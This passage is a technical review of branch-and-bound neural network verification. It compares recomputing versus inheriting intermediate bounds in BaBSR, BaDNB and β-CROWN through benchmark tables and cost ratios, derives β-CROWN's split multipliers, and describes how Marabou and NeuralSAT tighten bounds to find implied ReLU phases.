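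Once ρ is fixed, the problem separates into one small problem per layer. For an unstable neuron, the solver only compares the three corners of its triangle. It then adjusts ρ to raise the bound and repeats. The arithmetic is the same as in running and training a network, so a GPU can process hundreds of subproblems at once. With enough rounds the bound approaches the linear program's value, but the solver can stop at any time. Each child starts from its parent's multipliers. In these tests, the version the paper calls Proximal ran 100 rounds per subproblem.

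The benchmark has 100 robustness properties for each of the three networks. Each property has its own ε and a single rival class. A binary search on BaBSR's performance set the ε values, to avoid properties that are trivial or intractable for every method. The time limit is one hour.

De Palma and colleagues first changed only the output solver and kept BaBSR's branching rule and recomputed bounds. Gurobi ran on six processor cores, while Proximal ran on an Nvidia Titan Xp GPU.

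| Network | Gurobi: time and subproblems | Proximal: time and subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,352 s; 7,014 | 809 s; 166,478 |
| Wide | 1,237 s; 2,737 | 499 s; 80,704 |
| Deep | 783 s; 848 | 207 s; 18,140 |

Dividing time by the number of subproblems gives about 193, 452 and 923 milliseconds per subproblem with Gurobi, and 4.9, 6.2 and 11.4 with Proximal. The Proximal figures include all the verifier's work on a subproblem, including recomputing the hidden bounds. If recomputing them took about as long in the Gurobi runs, it accounted for at most 2.5 percent of the Gurobi time.

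With Proximal, the hidden bounds' share of the time is much larger. A third set of runs indicates how much. In these runs, De Palma and colleagues bounded the output by propagation alone, which takes a backward pass or two. Each subproblem still took 3.3, 4.1 and 5.4 milliseconds, about two thirds of Proximal's time on Base and Wide and half on Deep. Most of that time went to work other than bounding the output. Some of this work is branching and bookkeeping, so the figure doesn't isolate the hidden bounds, but it agrees with De Palma and colleagues' remark that even intermediate bounds that are quick to compute can take up a large portion of the running time.

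Those propagation-only runs also did poorly, hitting the time limit on 66, 84 and 53 percent of the properties even though they processed up to 736,000 subproblems on average. A verifier can therefore give up too much tightness for speed.

### Bounds from the root only

BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) combines the GPU solver with two further changes. The first is that it computes intermediate bounds only once, at the root, taking the better of the bounds from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter's method for each layer. De Palma and colleagues accepted looser bounds because their stated aim was to visit as many subproblems as possible in a given time.

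The second change is the branching rule, filtered smart branching. It uses quick-to-compute scores like BaBSR's to pick up to two candidate neurons per layer. For each candidate, it then bounds the output of both children by propagation. It splits the neuron whose worse child has the highest bound. This takes more computation than BaBSR's rule, but only for a handful of neurons.

To isolate the effect of the root-only policy, De Palma and colleagues ran a separate comparison in which every verifier used Proximal and filtered smart branching and only the intermediate bounds differed. The first policy, from BaBSR, recomputes the bounds after every split and keeps the better of those from interval propagation and Wong and Kolter's method. The second replaces interval propagation with CROWN and still recomputes after every split. The third computes the same CROWN-based bounds only at the root.

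| Network | Policy | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | BaBSR's bounds, every split | 526.77 s | 94,959 | 11% |
| Base | CROWN-based, every split | 384.60 s | 56,824 | 7% |
| Base | CROWN-based, root only | 329.46 s | 97,219 | 7% |
| Wide | BaBSR's bounds, every split | 245.67 s | 21,429 | 6% |
| Wide | CROWN-based, every split | 248.23 s | 15,750 | 6% |
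| Wide | CROWN-based, root only | 230.30 s | 43,953 | 6% |
| Deep | BaBSR's bounds, every split | 31.46 s | 1,704 | 0% |
| Deep | CROWN-based, every split | 17.95 s | 490 | 0% |
| Deep | CROWN-based, root only | 11.41 s | 534 | 0% |

With CROWN-based bounds, inheriting from the root took 14 percent less time than recomputing on Base, 7 percent less on Wide and 36 percent less on Deep. Inheriting needed more subproblems on all three, and the timeout rates were identical.

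The method used to compute the bounds mattered at least as much as how often the verifier ran it. On Deep, BaBSR's looser bounds led to 1,704 subproblems despite an update at every split, while CROWN-based bounds computed only at the root led to 534. On Base, the two policies needed about the same number of subproblems, but the root-only one was much faster. Switching to CROWN while still updating at every split cut the number of subproblems on Wide by a quarter but added 2.6 seconds, according to the table in De Palma and colleagues' paper, although they write that the switch saved time on all three networks.

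### The break-even rule

A verifier's running time is the number of subproblems N multiplied by the average time c spent on each. Recomputing is faster when

N_recomputed × c_recomputed < N_inherited × c_inherited,

or, after rearranging,

c_recomputed / c_inherited < N_inherited / N_recomputed.

The left side is the cost ratio, the factor by which recomputing raises the time per subproblem. The right side is the tree ratio, the factor by which it shrinks the tree. Recomputing pays only if the tree ratio is the larger of the two. For the CROWN-based policies the figures are:

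| Network | Time per subproblem, recomputed | Time per subproblem, inherited | Cost ratio | Tree ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8 ms | 3.4 ms | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Wide | 15.8 ms | 5.2 ms | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Deep | 36.6 ms | 21.4 ms | 1.7 | 1.1 |

These ratios necessarily agree with the measured times, because the time per subproblem is itself calculated by dividing one measurement by another. They help explain why recomputing was slower overall. On Wide, recomputing made the search tree much smaller, which nearly offset the extra time per subproblem. On Deep, it added relatively little time per subproblem, but the tree hardly shrank.

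The same rule explains BaBSR's choice. Recomputing CROWN-based bounds added about 3.4, 10.5 and 15.3 milliseconds per subproblem on the three networks. Gurobi took 193, 452 and 923 milliseconds, so each increase is around 2 percent. With a linear program for the output, recomputing would therefore save time if it removed slightly more than 2 percent of the subproblems. It would do so even on Deep, where it removed 8 percent, if that reduction carried over to the trees that Gurobi produces.

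Counting subproblems alone would have given the wrong answer in all three cases. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the number of subproblems as often a good approximation of total bounding time. That approximation is reasonable for comparing branching rules when all subproblems take about the same time, but not when the two verifiers do different amounts of work per subproblem.

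BaDNB makes this kind of comparison, but only for the output bound. It keeps a running average of how much a split raises the bound. It also estimates how much a longer run of the GPU solver would raise the bound, and multiplies that gain by the ratio of the shorter running time to the longer one. When the result exceeds the average gain from a split, BaDNB switches to the longer run. With this adjustment, the average time on Wide fell from 230 to 166 seconds, while the change on the other two networks was small.

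### What the timeouts conceal

The averages for Base and Wide make recomputing look better than it was, because De Palma and colleagues count each property that reaches the time limit as 3,600 seconds. Seven of the 100 Base properties timed out under both policies, which adds 252 seconds to each average. On Wide, six timeouts add 216 seconds, nearly all of both averages.

Removing them leaves the properties that each policy solved:

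| Network | Recomputed, average per solved property | Inherited, average per solved property |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 143 s | 83 s |
| Wide | 34 s | 15 s |
| Deep | 18 s | 11 s |

Inheriting now takes 42 percent less time on Base and 56 percent less on Wide, so the network with the smallest advantage in the published averages has the largest one here. (The seven or six unsolved properties need not be the same ones under both policies, though on a fixed benchmark most of them probably are.)

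Timeouts also distort the tree ratio. When both policies run for the full hour, the faster one gets through more subproblems. If every property timed out, the tree ratio would equal the ratio of their times per subproblem, and the two policies would appear to tie. If a subproblem takes as long in a timed-out run as in a successful one, timed-out runs account for about three quarters of the subproblems in the root-only average for Base and over nine tenths for Wide. Excluding them would lower the tree ratio from 1.7 to roughly 1.2 for Base and from 2.8 to roughly 1.3 for Wide, closer to the 1.1 for Deep, which had no timeouts.

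Recomputing saved about 0.2 levels of splitting on Base, 0.4 on Wide and 0.1 on Deep, where each level doubles the tree. To offset its extra computation, it needed to save about 1.0, 1.6 and 0.8 levels, respectively.

### Deep networks and early splits

Deep has the most bounds to recompute, up to 9,416 for one split, yet it has the lowest time ratio, probably in part because its trees are so small. Some work, such as computing the root bounds, is done once per property, and a GPU works inefficiently when there are too few subproblems to fill a batch. With only 500 subproblems, these overheads make up a large share of both policies' time per subproblem and pull their ratio towards 1. One sign of this is that the root-only policy averaged 21.4 milliseconds per subproblem on Deep, more than the 18.5 milliseconds of the policy that updates BaBSR's bounds at every split, although it does less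 work on each subproblem.

Small trees may also explain why recomputing achieved so little there. A balanced tree of 500 subproblems is about eight levels deep, so a typical branch fixes about eight of the 6,756 neurons. With so few splits, inherited bounds may stay close to recomputed ones. The averages are also consistent with the branching rule having favoured late layers, where a split changes few or no hidden bounds.

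Another experiment by De Palma and colleagues shows how splitting earlier layers can slow a verifier that recomputes bounds. They changed BaBSR's score to favour neurons whose split improves both children, and kept BaBSR's updates after every split. On Deep, the new score chose earlier layers more often. The average number of subproblems fell by 12 percent, from 15,443 to 13,573, but the average time rose by 9 percent, from 234 to 256 seconds, because each subproblem took about 24 percent longer on average. By the counts above, a first-layer split on Deep can affect nearly eight times as many bounds as a third-layer split, and neither score accounts for this.

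Filtered smart branching cut verification of the same network to 32 seconds and 1,702 subproblems while still recomputing BaBSR's bounds at every split. The change of branching rule gave a sevenfold reduction, far larger than either intermediate-bound policy's advantage over the other.

The branching rule also complicates the comparison of policies. In the worked example, the best first split was z₁ for a verifier that recomputes bounds and p for one that inherits them. De Palma and colleagues rightly used one rule for both policies to isolate the effect of the bounds, but a rule designed for recomputation might have produced smaller trees for the recomputing policy.

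### Partial updates and larger networks

Bunel and colleagues also tried an intermediate option, BaBSRL, which solves linear programs for the neurons of a single layer after each split and updates the other layers with BaBSR's faster methods. On 81 properties of small synthetic networks whose neurons within a layer are highly correlated, BaBSRL did better than both BaBSR, whose bounds are loose, and reluBaB, whose bounds take a lot of computation.

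Correlation makes the hidden bounds more valuable in two ways. When two neurons compute nearly the same sum, fixing the phase of one nearly fixes the phase of the other, and a linear program that contains the split constraint can detect this. BaBSR's scores also depend on the intermediate bounds, so outdated bounds lead to poor choices of the next split. Bunel and colleagues attribute part of BaBSRL's advantage to choosing better splits. However, a general mixed-integer solver beat all three on this set, so these results support partial updates more than they support BaBSRL itself.

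It is unclear how far the root-only result extends to other networks. The three networks have between 3,172 and 6,756 hidden neurons, which is small for image classifiers. All three come from Wong and Kolter's training method, which is designed to produce tight bounds under their relaxation. The root bounds would be looser on an ordinarily trained network, leaving more room to tighten them after a split.

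De Palma and colleagues tested BaDNB on two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 activations. BaDNB averaged 211 seconds on one and 667 on the other, compared with 842 and 1,249 for BaBSR with the same GPU solver. But the two methods differed in branching rule and solver running time as well as in intermediate bounds, and the three-way comparison of policies covers only the smaller networks.

The hardware also matters, because the relative time spent on recomputation depends on how quickly a GPU can bound thousands of neurons compared with one output. The Titan Xp dates from 2017. A newer GPU can bound more hidden neurons in parallel, but it can also use that capacity for more subproblems, so it is not obvious which policy gains. Faster output bounds clearly favour inheritance. With Beta-CROWN, Wang and colleagues later averaged 118 seconds and about 208,000 subproblems on Base, or about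 0.6 milliseconds per subproblem. That is less than a fifth of the time that recomputing CROWN-based bounds added in De Palma and colleagues' tests.

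## β-CROWN: split constraints as multipliers

β-CROWN, the method behind those 0.6-millisecond subproblems, brings the split constraints into linear bound propagation. Wang and colleagues give each constraint a multiplier β and tune the multipliers by gradient ascent. With ideal tuning, the output bound reaches the value of BaBSR's linear program without a solver. The same technique can also tighten the hidden bounds in every subproblem, which can raise the output bound further. In their own experiments, however, they computed the hidden bounds at the root and had every subproblem inherit them.

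### What plain propagation leaves out

After a split, plain CROWN uses the fixed phase but still minimises over the whole input box. In the worked network, this gave neuron p a lower bound of −3 instead of −1.

Ignoring the inequality can also prevent the search from finishing. Suppose the network has one input x in [−1, 1], and a child fixes two neurons as active, with pre-activations x − ½ and −x − ½, and has output 1 − 2x. The child is empty because its constraints require both x ≥ ½ and x ≤ −½. Plain CROWN still computes a minimum of −1, at x = 1. If there are no unstable neurons left to split, the empty child stays open.

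### Adding the constraints to the backward pass

β-CROWN records the splits of each hidden layer i in a diagonal matrix S⁽ⁱ⁾ with one entry per neuron. The entry is −1 if the split requires z ≥ 0, +1 if it requires z ≤ 0, and 0 if the neuron is unsplit. At every input inside the child, each entry multiplied by its neuron's pre-activation is therefore zero or negative.

If the verifier multiplies each of these products by a number β ≥ 0 and adds the results to its expression for f, the expression's value cannot increase anywhere inside the child, so any lower bound on the new expression there is also a lower bound on f.

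Let the row vector A⁽ⁱ⁾ hold the coefficients of layer i's outputs in the current expression for f. At the last hidden layer, these coefficients are the output weights. The backward pass takes three steps per layer.

1. Relax. Replace each ReLU with a line, which turns the coefficients into A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾. The diagonal matrix D⁽ⁱ⁾ has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. For an unstable neuron it has α if the coefficient is positive and u/(u − l) if the coefficient is negative.
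2. Add the constraints. The coefficients of the pre-activations become A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾.
3. Substitute. Insert the weighted sums that define the pre-activations, with weight matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾, to get the coefficients for the layer before:

A⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ = (A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾)W⁽ⁱ⁾.

The verifier collects the constants along the way. Only the second step is new, so an existing CROWN program needs one extra term per layer. When every β is zero, the result is the CROWN bound.

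In the worked example's lower bound on p in the active child, z₁ has coefficient 1 and its entry in S is −1, so the second step changes the coefficient to 1 − β. This gives the example's expression (1 − β)z₁ − 1, where setting β = 1 restored the bound of −1.

In a deeper network, a multiplier in a late layer changes the coefficients in all earlier layers. If a coefficient changes sign, the verifier uses the other line for that coefficient's ReLU.

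### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

The formal derivation starts from the minimum over the child's inputs. The verifier can write that constrained problem as a minimum over the whole box:

min over x of max over β ≥ 0 of [linear expression + βᵀSz].

The added term is never positive for an input that satisfies every constraint, so it is zero at the inner maximum. If an input violates a constraint, increasing that constraint's multiplier in β makes the term grow without limit, so the inner maximum is infinite and the input can't be the minimiser. This form is exact but awkward to compute, because the best β depends on x.

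β-CROWN exchanges the two operations. It fixes β first and then minimises over x, so a single β has to serve every input. The result can be lower than the exact value but never higher, a fact that optimisation theory calls weak duality. Wang and colleagues make this exchange at each layer, until only the inputs remain:

f(x) ≥ (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c for every x in the child.

Here β lists the multipliers of all layers. The vectors a and q, the matrix P and the constant c come from the weights, the hidden bounds and the relaxation lines. For a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε, the minimum of the right-hand side has a closed form:

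g(β) = −ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + (a + Pβ)·x₀ + q·β + c,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. As long as the relaxation lines stay fixed, g is concave in β, so gradient ascent can't get stuck on a lower peak.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent at any point without invalidating the proof. A negative β could make the bound invalid by raising the expression above f inside the child, so the ascent resets any negative multiplier to zero. Wang and colleagues report that their implementation takes 20 steps with Adam, a common gradient method, and tunes the slopes α along with β.

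### How an empty child closes

In the empty child with output 1 − 2x, a multiplier β on the second neuron's constraint gives

1 − 2x − β(−x − ½) = 1 + β/2 − (2 − β)x.

At β = 0 the minimum over the box is −1, as before. At β = 2 the input terms cancel and the bound is 2, so the child closes. If the verifier then raises both neurons' multipliers by the same amount t, the bound becomes 2 + t, which grows without limit as t increases. Contradictory constraints make the dual problem (the maximisation over multipliers) unbounded in this way.

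The verifier closes a child as soon as its bound is positive, so the bound doesn't have to grow to infinity. A fixed number of ascent steps can still fail to detect a contradiction. The verifier then keeps the empty child open and spends time on it, but the proof remains sound.

Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, no relaxation lines remain and g is concave in all the remaining variables. Wang and colleagues show that choosing the length of each step by line search then guarantees either finding the exact minimum or detecting the contradiction. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without a linear programming solver. They add that in practice most runs finish or reach the time limit before the verifier has split every unstable neuron.

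### The equivalence with linear programming

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed intermediate bounds, the maximum of g over all slopes 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and all multipliers β ≥ 0 equals the optimal value of the linear program that BaBSR uses. That program has a triangle relaxation for each unstable neuron and an inequality for each split.

The proof matches the tuned numbers with the linear program's dual variables, which are the weights on its constraints. Each β is the weight on one split constraint. Each α is the weight on h ≥ z divided by the sum of the weights on h ≥ z and h ≥ 0, the triangle's two lower edges. Every permitted choice of α and β thus corresponds to a valid dual solution, whose value can't exceed the linear program's optimum. The best choice attains that optimum because a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value.

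So β-CROWN can match the linear program but not beat it while the hidden bounds stay fixed. For example, in the inactive child of z₁ in the worked network, a linear program that inherits the interval for p also gives a bound of −0.133, because it uses the same outdated triangle.

The equivalence also holds only at the optimal α and β, which 20 ascent steps may not reach. A verifier with a slow but exact solver could close some child subproblems that β-CROWN leaves open, though it would process far fewer subproblems in the same time.

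### Joint optimisation of the hidden bounds

The verifier computes the bounds l and u by propagation, so it can tune them too. For each hidden neuron, β-CROWN uses separate slopes α′ and multipliers β′ for l and for u. The output bound depends on all these variables, and gradient ascent can adjust them together. The combined problem isn't concave, so the ascent may not reach the best value, but every permitted setting gives a valid bound.

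In the inactive child of z₁, this recomputation lifts the output bound to 0.2, which the linear program with inherited bounds can't reach.

Wang and colleagues describe this improvement as impossible in linear programming, which is true of a single program with fixed hidden bounds. But a verifier can also solve two programs for each hidden neuron, layer by layer, and build the final program from the results, as Bunel and colleagues' reluBaB does. With ideal solutions, this gives bounds at least as tight as those from joint optimisation, because tighter intervals always shrink the triangles. Joint optimisation has the advantage of running on a GPU and avoiding thousands of linear programs.

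When bounding a neuron in layer i, the formulation also leaves out splits in layer i and later layers, so a split can't tighten the intervals of neurons in its own layer or earlier ones. In the example from *Learning to Split*, where a ≤ 0 forces b ≤ 0 in the same layer, the interval for b would stay at [−2, 1]. The output bound may still improve because its own multipliers use the constraint on a, but b remains unstable and the verifier may waste a split on it.

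### How many variables this takes

Let s_k be the number of unstable neurons in layer k. A neuron in layer i needs a slope for every unstable neuron before it, once for l and once for u, or

2(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_{i−1})

slopes in total. For a network of L layers with d neurons each, the sum over all hidden neurons grows as L²d². Wang and colleagues reduce this to the order of L²d by giving all neurons in a layer the same α′ and β′. The bounds become somewhat looser, since the best slopes for one neuron are rarely the best for its neighbours.

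The Base network in De Palma and colleagues' benchmark has hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 100 neurons. If every neuron were unstable, each subproblem would need about 4.8 million variables with separate slopes, or 10,240 with shared slopes. Wang and colleagues process 1,024 subproblems of this network at once, so at four bytes per number, the separate slopes could fill about 20 of their GPU's 24 gigabytes, not counting gradients. These figures are upper limits, because real networks have many stable neurons.

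Sharing saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of backward passes, because each hidden neuron still needs two substitutions in every ascent step. After a first-layer split in Base, up to 2,248 hidden bounds can change, so 20 steps would take up to 44,960 substitutions for the hidden layers and 20 for the output.

### Measured gains from tighter hidden bounds

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the hidden bounds without any splitting, on seven networks from earlier work. With no splits there are no multipliers, so joint optimisation tunes only slopes. The results for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, on 200 images, are:

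| Method for the output | Source of the hidden bounds | Images verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s |
| Linear program | Wong and Kolter's method | 0.5% | 16 s |
| Linear program | CROWN | 3.5% | 22 s |
| Tuned propagation | Joint optimisation | 14.0% | 2.7 s |
| Linear program | Joint optimisation | 14.0% | 40 s |

Replacing CROWN's hidden bounds with jointly optimised ones quadrupled the share of images that the linear program verified. Tuned propagation verified the same share when given the same hidden bounds. The two methods, shown in the last two rows, also verified identical shares on each of the other six networks, as expected from the equivalence. On those six, tuned propagation took 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image, and the linear program took 95 to 1,451 seconds.

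The digit network is an extreme case. On the other six networks, which classify small colour photographs, joint optimisation verified at most one percentage point more images than a linear program using CROWN's hidden-layer bounds.

β-CROWN with branch and bound verified 70.5 percent of the images for the digit network, taking 21 seconds per image. Even the tightest hidden bounds in the table did much worse without splitting.

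### What the search recomputes in practice

The theory permits joint optimisation in every subproblem, with β′ multipliers for the splits. Wang and colleagues state in an appendix that their program supports this but that it took too much computation for the networks they tested. They instead computed all intermediate bounds once, before the first split. During the search, they changed only the split neuron's entry in those bounds and tuned α and β for the output bound.

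The reported searches therefore did not use the β′ multipliers, because there are no split constraints at the root for them to multiply. The results support using β to tighten the output bound, but they do not test recomputing hidden bounds under split constraints.

Wang and colleagues say that the looser bounds let the verifier explore many more subproblems and helped overall on most models. They don't name the exceptions or give timings for a search that recomputes hidden-layer bounds.

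A rough estimate supports their choice for Base. Recomputing CROWN-based bounds at the speed De Palma and colleagues measured would make each β-CROWN subproblem take about seven times as long. To offset that, recomputation would have to save 2.8 levels of splitting, compared with about 0.2 in their tests. Wang and colleagues' newer GPU would reduce the added time, and tuning the hidden bounds for 20 steps would increase it.

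The verifier α,β-CROWN, which grew out of this work and won the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, is still under development, and its documentation suggests that it follows the same policy. *Bound Options*, the settings page for its bounding library auto_LiRPA, lists an option named fix_intermediate_layer_bounds, which is on by default and restricts tuning to the last layer's bounds. A program that calls the library can switch this option off, so α,β-CROWN may behave differently in some configurations.

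MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for a 2026 MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists defaults of 100 steps for tuning α before the search and 50 steps per subproblem for tuning α and β during it. The 50 steps are two and a half times the number used in the 2021 experiments, and the extra steps tighten the output bound. The page lists no option for recomputing hidden bounds after a split.

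The same obstacle grows with network size. Zhou and colleagues, whose clipping method is now part of α,β-CROWN, say that refining both bounds of every neuron by direct optimisation is overwhelming. For the vision transformer they use as an example, an image classifier, one round would require solving 152,000 small optimisation problems.

### Fast-and-Complete and MN-BaB

Fast-and-Complete, the verifier by Xu and colleagues, runs CROWN on each subproblem with tuned slopes but no multipliers, and leaves contradictory splits to a linear programming solver. It also tunes hidden bounds, but Wang and colleagues point out that it uses a single slope per neuron for both the hidden bounds and the output. Sharing the slope keeps the number of variables on the order of Ld, or at most 3,172 for Base, but makes the bounds looser than separate slopes would.

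On Base, Fast-and-Complete averaged 695 seconds and reached the one-hour limit on 17 percent of the properties. Wang and colleagues also ran their verifier with β switched off, so that it treated splits much as Fast-and-Complete does. That version averaged 164 seconds and timed out on 4 percent of the properties, compared with 118 seconds and 3 percent with β. Most of the difference between the two verifiers therefore comes from other changes, such as the branching rule and the larger number of slopes.

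MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, keeps the β multipliers and adds similar ones for constraints that link several neurons in a layer. These constraints exclude combinations of values that the triangle relaxations of individual neurons allow, so MN-BaB's output bound can exceed that of the ordinary linear program even with fixed hidden bounds. MN-BaB can also recompute the bounds of layers after the split. Its branching rule divides each candidate's expected improvement by the computation the split would require, which addresses the problem that slowed BaBSR's modified rule on Deep.

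### The benchmark against BaDNB

Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on the same 300 properties as De Palma and colleagues, with the same branching rule as BaDNB and a one-hour limit:

| Network | β-CROWN: time, subproblems, timeouts | BaDNB: time, subproblems, timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 118.23 s; 208,018; 3% | 309.29 s; 38,239; 7% |
| Wide | 78.32 s; 116,913; 2% | 165.53 s; 11,214; 4% |
| Deep | 5.69 s; 41; 0% | 10.50 s; 368; 0% |

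β-CROWN took roughly half the time or less on all three networks and left fewer properties unsolved. These results show that a verifier can inherit its hidden bounds and still outperform the other verifiers of its time. They can't show that inheriting is better than recomputing, because BaDNB also inherits its bounds from the root. The two verifiers differ in how they bound the output, in how they compute the root's hidden bounds and in hardware. The BaDNB figures come from its own authors, who used a GPU from 2017, while Wang and colleagues used an RTX 3090.

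Hardware explains only part of the difference on Base. When Wang and colleagues repeated their runs on a single processor core, Base took an average of 249 seconds, still faster than BaDNB on its GPU. Wide and Deep took 178 and 47 seconds, both slower than BaDNB.

Timeouts distort the subproblem counts here too. On Base, the same algorithm averaged 7,886 subproblems on the single core, with 4 percent timeouts, and 208,018 on the GPU, with 3 percent. Three timeouts at 3,600 seconds account for 108 of the 118 seconds in the GPU's average. The table therefore does not show that β-CROWN needed five times as many subproblems as BaDNB to prove the same properties.

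No runs timed out on Deep, so its subproblem counts do reflect the size of the trees. β-CROWN needed 41 subproblems on average and BaDNB 368, which amounts to about three fewer levels of splitting for β-CROWN, even though it never recomputed hidden-layer bounds after the root.

### Spending the effort at the root

Root bounds have a major advantage over recomputed ones because the verifier computes them once and every subproblem benefits. If a subproblem takes 0.57 milliseconds, as on Base, the verifier recovers an extra second spent at the root if it avoids about 1,750 subproblems. If it did the same extra work inside each subproblem, it would have to recover that second every time.

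Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of joint optimisation by switching it on and off. The last column shows averages that exclude timeouts by subtracting 3,600 seconds for each one.

| Network | Joint optimisation | Average time | Average subproblems | Timeouts | Average per solved property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | off | 139.83 s | 133,346 | 3% | 33 s |
| Base | on | 118.23 s | 208,018 | 3% | 11 s |
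| Wide | off | 91.01 s | 73,713 | 2% | 19 s |
| Wide | on | 78.32 s | 116,913 | 2% | 6 s |
| Deep | off | 5.22 s | 100 | 0% | 5.2 s |
| Deep | on | 5.69 s | 41 | 0% | 5.7 s |

The published averages suggest a modest gain of about 15 percent on Base and Wide. On the properties the verifier solved, the time fell by about two thirds. It can therefore be worth using a lot of computation on inherited bounds, as long as this is done before the search.

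On Deep, with the β multipliers on, joint optimisation cut the average number of subproblems from 100 to 41 but made verification slightly slower. The trees were already so small that the extra work at the root took longer than solving the 59 subproblems it saved. The multipliers had a smaller effect on tree size, cutting the average from 66 to 41 when joint optimisation was on.

Wang and colleagues went much further for four small networks that classify handwritten digits, all fully connected with 100 or 200 neurons per layer. Before the search began, the verifier spent 80 percent of its time budget on integer programs for some of the hidden bounds. An integer program represents the phase of each earlier ReLU with a variable that must be 0 or 1, so it needs no triangles. To find the exact range of a hidden neuron, the solver must finish a separate branch-and-bound search for each bound,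 which can take exponential time.

The verifier used the remaining 20 percent of the budget for β-CROWN and proved robustness for 62 to 77 percent of 1,000 images, depending on the network. PRIMA, which uses multi-neuron constraints without branching, proved 43 to 69 percent. On individual networks, β-CROWN's result was 8 to 19 percentage points higher. Wang and colleagues report that the tighter hidden bounds helped, but they publish no run without the integer programs, so how much the bounds helped is unknown.

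Wang and colleagues also say that the method doesn't scale to networks larger than these, for which they used 16 processor threads to solve the integer programs. For all their other networks, they computed the root's hidden bounds by joint optimisation.

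## Marabou and NeuralSAT: tightening to find ReLUs whose phase is now forced

Marabou and NeuralSAT recompute the bounds on hidden neurons after every split, which Wang and colleagues found too slow in β-CROWN. The tighter bounds raise the output bound, as in the verifiers above, but these two solvers also use them to find implied phases, so the search doesn't have to split on neurons whose phase is already forced. Each implied phase halves the number of phase combinations left below the current subproblem and may force the phases of other neurons.

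### A search over phases

Both programs take their search from SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Each unstable ReLU becomes a variable, true for active and false for inactive. A second component uses arithmetic to check whether any input in the box could produce the phases fixed so far and violate the property. This combination is called DPLL(T), from the initials of the four inventors of the SAT algorithm and a T for "theory", which here means linear arithmetic.

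The search goes through the following loop.

1. Split. Choose an unstable neuron and a phase for it. The number of choices made so far is the decision level.
2. Tighten. Recompute the intermediate bounds with the new phase and its split constraint.
3. Record. Fix the phase of every neuron whose bounds no longer cross zero, and label it with the current decision level.
4. Repeat. Each implied phase removes a triangle from the relaxation, which may tighten other bounds, so continue until no new phases appear.
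5. Check. If the constraints contradict each other, no counterexample has these phases.
6. Backtrack. Undo the choices behind the contradiction, along with everything derived from them, and try the other phase.

These solvers look for a counterexample, so they add the violation of the property to the constraints. They therefore close a subproblem by finding a contradiction.

### A chain of implied phases

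Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, introduce NeuralSAT with a small network. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−2, 2], and its two hidden neurons have pre-activations

a = 1 − ½x₁ + ½x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Flipping the sign to match the earlier examples gives the output f = 1 + ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), and the solver must prove that f is never negative. At the root, a lies in [−½, 2½] and b in [−4, 2], so interval arithmetic gives f ≥ −1. NeuralSAT splits on b.

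If b is inactive, f = 1 + ReLU(a) ≥ 1, and the child closes. If b is active, then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, the range of x₂ shrinks to [0, 2]. On this smaller box a is at least ½, so a is active. Interval arithmetic still gives only f ≥ −½, but with both phases known, f = 3 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which has a minimum of ½ over the box. The child therefore closes without a split on a.

The chain can start before the first split, from the assumption that the property fails. If f < 0, then ReLU(b) > 1 + ReLU(a) ≥ 1, so b is active and x₁ + x₂ > 2. This requires x₂ > 1, which makes a > 1 and therefore active. ReLU(b) must then exceed 2, the upper bound on b. This contradiction proves the property with two implied phases and no splits.

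(Linear bound propagation also proves this property at the root, if it uses the slope α = ⅔ for the lower line of a. The network is a good illustration of implied phases but doesn't need them.)

### What Marabou tightens

Marabou computes bounds for the network every time the search reaches a new state, starting from the most recent bounds (Wu, Isac et al., 2024). By default it uses DeepPoly, a linear bound propagation method that *Marabou 2.0* groups with CROWN. Users can choose from six other methods, ranging from interval propagation to integer programs. Marabou passes the new bounds directly to its search procedure, which uses a linear solver to look for values that satisfy all the constraints. The solver works with the split constraints, so it can detect contradictions that DeepPoly misses.

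Before the first split, Marabou also propagates bounds repeatedly through all the query's constraints and removes every ReLU whose phase the resulting bounds fix. The chain that starts from f < 0 is an example of this propagation.

Marabou can undo a split easily because it represents each split as a change to one bound. For each ReLU with output h and pre-activation z, it adds a variable s = h − z, which is never negative. The active phase is then s ≤ 0 and the inactive phase is h ≤ 0, so neither needs a new equation. Wu and colleagues found that this change cut the running time of Marabou's own linear solver by more than 50 percent. Marabou stores bounds and phases in data structures that are tied to the depth of the search and automatically restore the earlier values when the search backtracks.

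### What NeuralSAT tightens

NeuralSAT tightens bounds in every pass through its loop, unless the logical rules alone give a contradiction. It first gives a linear programming solver the constraints for the known phases, leaving out ReLUs whose phase is open. If the solver finds no contradiction, NeuralSAT uses it to narrow the range of each input. It then uses the auto_LiRPA library to bound all hidden neurons and the output over the narrowed input ranges, and records any ReLU phases these bounds imply.

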